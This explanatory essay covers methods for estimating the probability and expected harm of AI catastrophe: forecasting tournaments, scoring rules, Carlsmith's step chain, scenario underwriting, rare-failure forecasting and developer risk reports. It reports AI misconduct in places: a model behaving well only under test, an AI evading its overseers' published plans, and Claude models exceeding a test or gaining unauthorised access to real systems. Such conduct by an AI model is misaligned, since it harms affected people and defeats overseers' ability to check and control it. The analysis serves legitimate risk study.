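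Squaring the error makes the difference between two small probabilities almost vanish. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1 per cent scores 0.000001. The second probability is ten times lower, but it improves the score by only about 0.0001. Moving from 60 to 61 per cent on an event that does happen improves the score by about 80 times as much.

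*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half of them toss-ups and half about events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses at the toss-ups scores 0.125, where lower is better. Another who knows only how often the rare events happen on average, but is moderately good at the toss-ups, ranks higher with a score of about 0.1.

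The logarithmic score does better near zero. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and here a higher score is better. Moving from 60 to 61 per cent on an event that happens raises the score only about twice as much as moving from 1 to 0.1 per cent on one that doesn't. A forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecast can offset. For these reasons, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the logarithmic score for existential risks.

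An ordinary track record gives very little information about how accurate a forecaster's small probabilities are. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never forecasts below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, the two differ on only one question in a hundred. A judge would need around 100 million questions to have a 95 per cent chance of the better forecaster getting the better logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

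Those enormous numbers come from the mix of questions, and a set that contains only rare events needs far fewer questions. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many comparable, independent events a 0.1 per cent chance, another gives each a 1 per cent chance, and a judge starts with equal confidence in both. Each time an event doesn't happen, the odds in favour of the first forecaster rise by a factor of 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009, because the first gave that outcome a 99.9 per cent chance and the second gave it 99 per cent. After *n* cases without an event, the odds are about 1.009 to the power *n*, which reaches 20 to 1 after about 330 cases.

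| Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Cases without the event that favour the lower by 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | about 32 |
| 0.38% | 3% | about 110 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 330 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | about 3,300 |

A single occurrence of the event cancels much of this evidence, because it moves the odds tenfold towards the forecaster who said 1 per cent. It then takes about 250 more cases without the event to move them back.

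The second row uses the 2022 medians for extinction from AI. A marine insurer could gather data on 110 comparable voyages in a week, but nobody can gather data on 110 comparable cases of a planet building very powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the usual substitutes for such cases, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

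A probability can be useful even when the event is unique. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that on one view all events are unique in some way, and they show how to make forecasts of one-off political events more accurate. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that there has to be one correct group of comparable cases. A forecaster can choose a method whose probabilities match outcomes across whichever cases matter to her. That works for elections or coups, but no set of past cases includes human extinction.

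*Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk* found that experts and superforecasters did equally well on 38 short-range questions from the tournament that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on such questions and beliefs about existential risk. Simple rules, such as extending a trend, also did well, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

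Evidence from the next few years may not settle the matter either. The institute later brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25 per cent and others at 0.1 per cent. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Karger told Rodriguez that the best of these events would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

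Longer records are rare. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts over decades in some fields, though specialists in both of these subjects had a long history to study.

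Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a faster test called reciprocal scoring, in which a team of good forecasters predicts the median answer of another team and learns its score within days. In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This only weakly supports the lower numbers, because predicting what other people think is a different skill from predicting whether AI will kill everyone, and a whole group can share the same mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor add that medians from the first tournament are now public, so future participants can score well by staying close to them.

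### What rounding costs

If forecasters can't tell small probabilities apart, rounding their answers shouldn't make those answers less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this with 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions about world politics. They divided the probability scale into seven equal bands, moved every forecast to the middle of its band and recalculated the Brier scores. The lowest band ran from 0 to 14 per cent, so a forecast of 2 per cent became about 7.

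Rounding in that lowest band made superforecasters' average score on a question 86 per cent worse and their median score 32 per cent worse, so their precision near zero evidently contained real information. For forecasters as a whole, rounding made the average score 3 per cent worse but slightly improved the median, and under the logarithmic score both improved. Some of these forecasters had probably been too confident that unlikely events wouldn't happen, so rounding their answers upwards protected them from heavy penalties.

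This is good evidence for asking skilled people to distinguish 2 per cent from 7. It can't show that they can distinguish 0.1 per cent from 1, because the study put both in the same band and never compared them. The questions were also much easier to check than questions about extinction. The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed.

A large practical error can also have little effect on a forecast's accuracy score. If the true probability is 0.1 per cent, rounding it up to 1 per cent worsens the expected Brier score by less than 0.0001 but multiplies the estimated number of expected deaths by ten.

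### Combining several forecasts

Suppose nine forecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a tenth puts it at 20 per cent. The median is 0.1 per cent and the mean is 2.1 per cent, so using the mean instead of the median makes the expected harm about twenty times larger.

A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 0.17 per cent. It converts each probability into odds, so that 20 per cent becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. It then multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back into a probability. The methods differ most in how they treat the person who disagrees:

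| Tenth forecaster says | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.17% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.32% |

The median is the safest choice when some answers may be careless or strategic, because one person who types 20 instead of 0.2 will barely move it. It also has a good record on ordinary questions. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than individuals' forecasts by roughly one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individuals' accuracy varied. But a well-informed dissenter has no more effect on the median than a typing error does.

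If a reader thinks one of the ten forecasters has the right view of the world, and that each is equally likely to be right, the reader's probability of catastrophe should be the mean of the ten forecasts. The nine who say 0.1 per cent contribute only 0.09 percentage points of it, and the tenth contributes the rest, so anyone who uses the mean should read the tenth forecaster's reasons closely.

The geometric mean of odds treats a move from 0.1 to 1 per cent as about as important as a move from 1 to 10. It also handles new evidence consistently. If everyone learns something that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, which is not true of the mean of the probabilities. Its weakness is that a single forecast of zero makes the combined forecast zero, whatever the other nine people think, as in the first row of the table. A single forecast of 100 per cent would likewise make the combined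 forecast 100 per cent. Of the forecasts that Friedman and colleagues studied, 19 per cent were either 0 or 100 per cent.

None of the three methods works well when a panel splits into camps. If eleven people say 25 per cent and ten say 0.1 per cent, the median is 25 per cent, but it falls to 0.1 per cent if two people from the first camp leave. The institute's 22 participants were divided in roughly this way, and a single average would have hidden that much of their disagreement was about timing. The two groups nearly agreed on the chance of a broader set of disasters from AI over the next 1,000 years, which the worried group put at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30 per cent.

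Averaging cancels errors only if they point in different directions. The project that collected Friedman and colleagues' data won its forecasting competition by giving more weight to people with good records and then pushing the combined forecast towards 0 or 100 per cent. That last step makes sense when people hold different evidence and would be more confident if they shared it. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have mostly read the same arguments, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they share biases too. Pushing a combined forecast of 0.17 per cent closer to zero would then add confidence without evidence to support it.

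### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very low probability usually rests on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg allow for this by calculating the total probability as the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if it is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose a calculation gives a disaster a one in a billion chance. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, and the risk would be 1 per cent in that case, the possible flaw contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The original estimate adds almost nothing to that, so the risk, given what the analyst knows, is about 10,000 times higher than she calculated. Making the calculation more precise wouldn't change this.

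Checking the argument would reduce the total risk. If a second, independent argument reaches the same conclusion and also has a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both fail is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about one in 90 million. If both arguments rely on the same assumption, though, they can fail together, and most of this benefit disappears.

Allowing for doubt about one's own reasoning tends to raise tiny probabilities enormously but lower large ones only modestly. If an argument puts the risk at 20 per cent but has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, and the risk is only 0.1 per cent if it is wrong, the overall estimate is still about 14 per cent.

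This is a serious problem for the public's answer of one in 30 million. Someone who means that number literally must be almost certain that they have overlooked nothing about a technology that doesn't yet exist. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that they are mistaken, and the risk in that case is 1 per cent, the probability becomes 300 times higher. But this correction can't produce a reliable figure by itself, because both new inputs are judgments. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a model can't be used to estimate the probability that it is wrong.

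### Whether such numbers should inform policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't rely on probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic using past cases, a trusted theory or personal judgment. For AI extinction they find no comparable cases and no theory like the physics that helps astronomers estimate asteroid risk. That leaves judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave forecasts from 0.25 to 12 per cent, and 12 per cent was at least 100 times the forecast at the bottom of the superforecasters' middle half. The forecasters' written reasons contained speculation that anyone might offer and hardly any quantitative models.

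They also expect most of the errors to be overestimates. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and overestimating a rare event barely affects a forecaster's track record. Underestimating one can bring an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score, so they argue that a forecaster who considers a wide range of probabilities plausible does best to give one near the top of that range.

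A forecaster who thinks 0.01 and 1 per cent are equally likely to be the right probability maximizes her expected score by answering with the mean, about 0.5 per cent, which is also the figure needed to calculate expected harm. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reject scoring rules that deliberately punish underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates. They want forecasts to stay neutral and would leave any extra caution to the people who make the decision.

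Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do with AI owes them a justification, and a panel's median estimate of 3 per cent is a poor one if the panel can't explain where the number came from. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

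The usual reply is that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states it. Friedman and colleagues make this argument about foreign policy, saying that nobody can sensibly support a high-stakes decision without believing it is likely enough to succeed. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $20 trillion, about what Covid-19 cost the United States. The rule pays for itself if the chance without the rule is above 0.1 per cent. A minister who rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the chance were lower, and an explicit number would let others challenge her.

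The reply has limits, because a decision shows only which side of a threshold someone is on, and the minister might have objected to the rule on grounds of liberty instead of cost. But it applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk. That is a claim about probability, and it needs the same kind of support as the claims they reject.

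A wide range of forecasts can also be enough to decide on. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts all lie above 0.1 per cent, the probability at which the $10 billion rule pays for itself, so those experts can agree on the rule without agreeing on a probability. If the rule cost $1 trillion, it would pay for itself only above 10 per cent, which falls inside the experts' range, so their forecasts of extinction wouldn't settle whether to adopt it.

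## Building an estimate from scenarios, tests and models

An analyst can build an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe from parts instead of asking people for one overall number. She can list the steps that lead to disaster and multiply their probabilities, or have one team write disaster scenarios and another quantify them. She can also measure how often an AI model misbehaves, or rely on a developer's assessment of its own models. All of these methods require judgment, but they make it easier to see where that judgment is used, so a critic can dispute one part without rejecting the whole estimate.

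### Multiplying a chain of conditions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that people permanently lose control to AI systems that seek power for themselves. He split the scenario into six steps, all occurring by 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | 65% |
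| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

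Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. The table shows only his 2021 estimates, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Errors in the individual steps compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the final estimate from 5 to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to under 2 per cent. Hardly anyone can tell a 40 per cent chance from a 50 per cent one on questions like these. When Carlsmith used his own low and high figures for the steps, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

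Critics can therefore object that the precision is invented. That is a good reason to report a wide range, but it doesn't show whether 5 per cent is too high or too low. They can also object that the chain misses other routes to disaster, and any such route would raise the estimate. Carlsmith acknowledged that his figure was a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second step. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also left out disasters in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, so his 5 per cent was not a full estimate of p(doom).

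The format can also push the answer down. Someone who never gives a step more than 90 per cent can't get more than 53 per cent from six steps, or 28 per cent from twelve. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. By the fifth step, AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, and someone who forgets this might answer 10 per cent instead of 40, which would cut the final result to 1.3 per cent.

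Carlsmith also thought his estimate might be too high, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both, but only roughly.

One way to check the estimate is to divide the argument into different steps and see whether the answer changes. Carlsmith's three-step version also gave about 5 per cent, though he thought this a weak test because he was already used to the six steps. It would be a better test if someone who hadn't seen the six-step version divided the argument.

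Events can test the chain too. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to give people warning before AI did a trillion dollars of damage. If damage on that scale came without warning, his 65 per cent for that step would look too low. If people used such systems for decades and the systems never sought power, his probabilities for the third and fourth steps would look too high. A catastrophe that skipped a step would show that the chain was incomplete.

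The chain also lets a reader update one part at a time. Someone who thinks the first two steps have already happened, and accepts Carlsmith's figures for the other four, gets just under 10 per cent.

### Writing scenarios and pricing them separately

*Dark Speculation* deals with disasters that nobody has thought of yet. It proposes a permanent programme in which one group keeps imagining new AI catastrophes and a group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each would be.

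Scenario-based estimates of AI catastrophe could be modelled on an American terrorism insurance programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One of its scenarios is a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, time of day, amounts of explosive and caesium, and wind direction. Insurers report their likely losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

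In the AI version, an agency writes a scenario as a sequence of events. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and contaminates twenty New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then ride. The underwriters estimate the chance of such an event over a given period and the loss if it happens. The agency combines their answers with data on real disasters, publishes the new total and writes another scenario.

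The mathematics comes from insurance. Catastrophes of each kind arrive at random, at some average rate per year, and each causes a loss that also varies at random. The expected yearly loss is then a sum like the one for the town by the river, here with three invented scenarios:

| Scenario | Rate | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty AI shuts down a regional power grid | 1 in 50 years | $10 billion | $0.2 billion |
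| AI-assisted cyberattack on banks worldwide | 1 in 500 years | $500 billion | $1 billion |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 1 in 10,000 years | $20 trillion | $2 billion |

The total is $3.2 billion a year, but it would be $1.2 billion if nobody had thought of the pandemic. The same table gives a point on an exceedance curve. If each loss equals the average for its row, the chance of at least one loss of $500 billion or more within ten years is about 2 per cent. If the scenarios overlap, the sum will count some disasters twice.

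*Dark Speculation* shows mathematically that an analyst who relies mostly on past events will underestimate the expected loss. If she counts only a quarter of the imagined risk, she misses three quarters of its expected loss. But the proof measures her error against the underwriters' own estimates and assumes that their mistakes cancel out on average. It therefore shows what the process would add if the underwriters estimated well, and nobody has yet shown that they would.

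The two groups stay separate because a good story can seem more likely than it is. Writers should be free to imagine the worst, and underwriters to judge its probability close to zero. If the same people did both jobs, they might defend their own scenario or leave out ideas they expected to score badly. Separation won't help if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. The paper finds that, in that case, an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay AI without good reason.

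Adding detail to a scenario helps an underwriter estimate the damage, but it also makes that exact event less likely. A radioactive bomb has almost no chance of going off on that Atlanta corner at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday, but one going off in some American city within ten years might be worth insuring against. The underwriters therefore have to agree on which wider class of events the scenario represents, and the rate they give depends heavily on that choice.

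The basic model also treats catastrophes as independent, but one successful cyberattack may inspire others, and a failed power grid can bring down hospitals and banks. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges this. It also considers the possibility that an AI system hostile to its overseers might avoid every plan they had published and choose another. Some scenarios might therefore have to stay secret, which would make them harder for outsiders to check.

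An agency could test the process by giving the same scenario to two teams of underwriters who don't confer. If their rates differed a hundredfold, neither rate would be much use. Real disasters would be a harsher test. If a disaster fitted no scenario on file, the scenario writers would have missed something, and if losses regularly fell far outside the estimates, the underwriters would have misjudged severity.

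### Estimating how often a model fails

Developers can test an AI model directly, which they can't do with a civilisation. The obvious method, giving the model many tasks and counting its failures, works badly when failures are rare. If a model fails once in a billion uses, a test of a million uses has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding no failures.

The next table shows which failure rates a test with no failures can rule out. If the true rate were higher than the one in the second column, the test would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure.

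| Uses tested without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to forecast failures that a small test would miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

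A model can give different answers to the same query, so a query that looks safe may still have a one in a million chance of producing, say, instructions for making a poison gas. The researchers measure this probability for every query in the test, which shows how close each one came to causing a failure. They then estimate how much higher the highest probability would be in a larger set of queries.

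Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it will shrink by a third of its current size each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one produces a harmful answer |
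|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

The assumption comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, such as the highest flood in a century. If *p* is a query's chance of producing a harmful answer, the query's score is −log(−log *p*). For many kinds of data, the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

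They tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did so 72 per cent of the time. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong.

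The forecasts covered sets of queries at most a thousand times larger than the test set. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extending the line by a factor of a million, and nobody checked whether it stays straight that far. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, but real attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model.

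The problem is worse if a model can detect when it is being tested. If it behaves well only during tests, its measured probabilities of failure will all be low, and so will the forecast. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes looking for signs of danger in the model's internal structure instead of searching for a query that makes it fail.

Its simplest example is a program that classes an action as catastrophic only if 20 separate features inside the model are active at once. If each is active in one case in 100, and they are independent, the probability that all 20 are active together is 10⁻⁴⁰. No feasible amount of testing could measure a rate that low. For real models, the center describes the range of activity in a network's first layer with a few statistics, such as averages and correlations. It then calculates how each later layer would change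 those statistics, and uses the final ones to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output.

This calculation can be badly wrong if the features aren't independent. If the model activated all 20 whenever it detected that nobody was watching, and this happened in one case in 100, the true probability would be one in 100, not 10⁻⁴⁰. The center hopes to detect this kind of structure, because a model that causes harm on purpose should do so far more often than one that causes it by accident. But the center doesn't yet know how to build a reliable program for recognising catastrophes. In the experiments it describes, its methods did no better than importance sampling, which tests suspicious inputs more often and then corrects the estimate to account for this.

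Even if we knew a model's exact failure rate, we would still need to know how often a failure leads to a catastrophe. Suppose a model fails once in a billion uses and people use it a billion times a day. It then fails about 365 times a year. If one failure in 10 million leads to a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 0.004 per cent. If one in 10,000 does, it is about 3.6 per cent. The chance that a failure leads to a catastrophe depends on who receives the harmful answer, what they do with it and who stops them, and testing the model can't reveal any of that. The calculation also leaves out that copies of the same model may fail together, and that people can cause a catastrophe with a model that works exactly as intended.

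Frequent failures can also do limited harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. That failure rate of 21 per cent would clearly be wrong as an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

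Developers can check an extreme-value forecast by predicting the worst result in the next 100,000 real uses, then comparing the prediction with what happens. If results are repeatedly far above the predictions, either the trend found in testing doesn't hold for rarer events or users are behaving differently from testers. Methods that use the model's internals need a different check. Researchers could train a model to fail on a secret, very rare signal, then see whether a team that doesn't know the signal estimates the failure rate correctly.

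### A developer's overall judgment

Developers also reach an overall judgment by combining their test results with everything else they know about a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models, which have aims their developers didn't intend. It concludes that, as of July 2026, the risk was low.

Anthropic's argument has eight parts. The company says its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that the misalignment it already knows about should do little harm. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that affects everything it does and that tests have missed. It also says the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations is low. It argues that safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe from known or situational misalignment, and would be somewhat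 likely to stop one from the pervasive kind. Finally, it argues that it has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong, and that there is little risk of somebody deliberately building a misaligned model.

Several of these arguments would have to be wrong before a catastrophe happened, but one mistaken assumption could undermine several of them at once. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Either could make both the tests and the monitoring look better than they are.

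METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not their safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

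The reason for the rating matters as much as the rating, because it affects how long the rating stays valid. If models are safe because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each more capable model needs a new assessment, and the July rating can't be carried forward to 2027. Good evidence that the models had the right aims might have supported the rating for longer.

Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high, and the methods give a "low" rating 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 50 per cent of the time when it is high. A "low" rating would then reduce her estimate only to about 12 per cent. If the methods gave a high risk a "low" rating only 5 per cent of the time, the same rating would reduce her estimate to about 1 per cent.

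METR's review has limits too. METR based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions, and METR says the review's conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's checks.

METR had much more access to private data for a November review of another danger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

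A rating in words is also hard to use in a calculation. "Low" might mean one in 100 to one reader and one in 100,000 to another. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from misaligned actions by the previous summer's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Readers can't tell from the change in wording whether Anthropic thought the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

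A serious incident of a kind that the report called unlikely would count against the judgment. So would evidence that the developer had missed incidents in its own records, and Anthropic has already found one such case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set that it had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

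## Calculating expected harm

Written as a formula, expected harm is:

expected harm = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + p₃ × L₃ + …

Here L₁, L₂ and so on are the possible losses, and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities. For the imaginary town by the river, the flood makes up most of the sum because it destroys 1,000 times as many houses as a fire that burns down a single house, but is only 150 times less likely in a given year.

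The area under the exceedance curve gives the same total. For the town, this means adding the probability of losing at least one house (40.2 per cent), at least two (10.2 per cent), at least three (0.2 per cent) and so on up to 1,000. A year in which three houses burn adds to the first three terms, so it counts three times, as it should. The first two terms come to about 0.5 and the other 998 come to about 2.0, which makes 2.5 houses a year. On a graph, the flood is a strip only 0.2 per cent high but 998 houses wide, and it covers 80 per cent of the area. When losses can take any value, the sum becomes an integral:

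expected harm = ∫ P(L > x) dx, from x = 0 upwards

This version suits forecasts of AI catastrophe, because surveys usually ask for the probability of a loss above some threshold.

### The panel's forecasts for 2050

The main example uses the 2026 medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity would kill at least 820 million.

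| AI event by 2050 | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a tenth of humanity dies, slow AI progress | 1% | at least 820 million | at least 8.2 million |
| Over a tenth of humanity dies, rapid AI progress | 5% | at least 820 million | at least 41 million |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 62% | unknown | 8.2 million if the average is about 13 million deaths |

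To match the lower figure, the smaller event would have to kill about 13 million people on average, close to the 15 million casualties that Cirillo and Taleb list for the First World War. To match the higher figure, it would have to kill about 66 million. Most of the accidents and cyberattacks that the panel had in mind would kill far fewer, so the rare catastrophe accounts for most of the expected deaths.

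That conclusion can hold even if the forecasts are far off. If the smaller event killed 10,000 people on average, it would account for 6,200 expected deaths. The larger event would account for as many at a probability of about one in 130,000, so the experts' 1 per cent could be 1,300 times too high and the two would still be equal. Even this margin might not be enough if experts' answers are as sensitive to the format of the question as the public's, which fell by a factor of 600,000 when researchers changed it.

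The table has other weaknesses. Its medians come from separate questions, so they don't form any one person's distribution. An expert who gives the smaller event 62 per cent might give the larger one 0.01 per cent or 20 per cent. The forecasts for the larger event are also conditional on a rate of AI progress, while the 62 per cent isn't. And the smaller event can qualify through financial damage alone, so the chance of an AI event that kills at least 50 people is probably below 62 per cent. If it is, the smaller event would have to be even deadlier to match the larger one in expected harm.

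The biggest gap is in the middle of the loss range, because the panel gives probabilities but says little about how large the losses would be once an event happens. If we treat its answers as two points on an exceedance curve, the curve could fall from 62 to 1 per cent just after 50 deaths or just before 820 million. That part of the curve could therefore contribute anywhere from 8 million to about 500 million expected deaths. Asking the panel about an event that kills at least a million people, with no alternative threshold in dollars, would narrow the range considerably.

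### How the exponent decides the answer

The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If *m* is the smallest loss it covers, the probability of a loss larger than *x* is

P(L > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is above 1, the expected loss is αm ÷ (α − 1), and losses larger than *x* account for a share of it equal to (m ÷ x)^(α − 1).

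| Exponent α | Share of events over 1,000 times the minimum | Share of expected loss they carry | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 2 × minimum |
| 1.5 | 0.003% | 3% | 3 × minimum |
| 1.1 | 0.05% | 50% | 11 × minimum |

With an exponent of 1.1, one event in 2,000 causes a loss more than 1,000 times the minimum, and those events account for half the expected loss. With an exponent of 2, events that large are 500 times rarer and account for only a thousandth of the expected loss. Their rarity explains part of that difference, but with an exponent of 2 even the largest one in 2,000 events would account for only about 2 per cent of the expected loss.

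We can divide the losses into tenfold bands: 1 to 10 times the minimum, 10 to 100 times, and so on. With an exponent of 2, events in each band are 100 times rarer than in the band below but only ten times larger, so each band adds a tenth as much to the expected loss. With an exponent of 1.1, they are about 12.6 times rarer and ten times larger, so each band adds 79 per cent as much as the one before. An analyst who stops after three bands at this exponent misses half the expected loss.

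A value of 1.1 is realistic for some quantities. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* estimates almost exactly this value for the fortunes of the richest Americans in 2003, though it lists the figure as 2.09 because its convention makes every exponent one higher. If all American wealth followed the same curve, the richest fifth of the population would hold about 86 per cent of it.

When the exponent is close to 1, a small error in it greatly changes the average loss. The average is 11 times the minimum loss at an exponent of 1.1, 21 times at 1.05 and 101 times at 1.01. Data on a few dozen disasters would not be enough to distinguish between these exponents.

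### Infinite averages and caps

At an exponent of exactly 1, every tenfold band adds the same amount to the expected loss. The bands never end, so the total has no limit. Below 1, each band adds more than the last. In both cases, the distribution has an infinite mean.

Any real set of records still has a finite average, but *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that this average varies enormously from one set of records to the next, so it is a poor guide to future losses. Pooling risks can also fail. Trout and colleagues warn that if one loss can be far larger than the rest of an insurer's business, each new policy may add exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums.

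Exponents this low are common in studies of disasters. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) lists estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents, about 0.7 for some windstorm losses and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. It also lists 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber risks, which is relevant because LEAP's forecasters named cyberattacks among the most likely causes of the smaller AI event.

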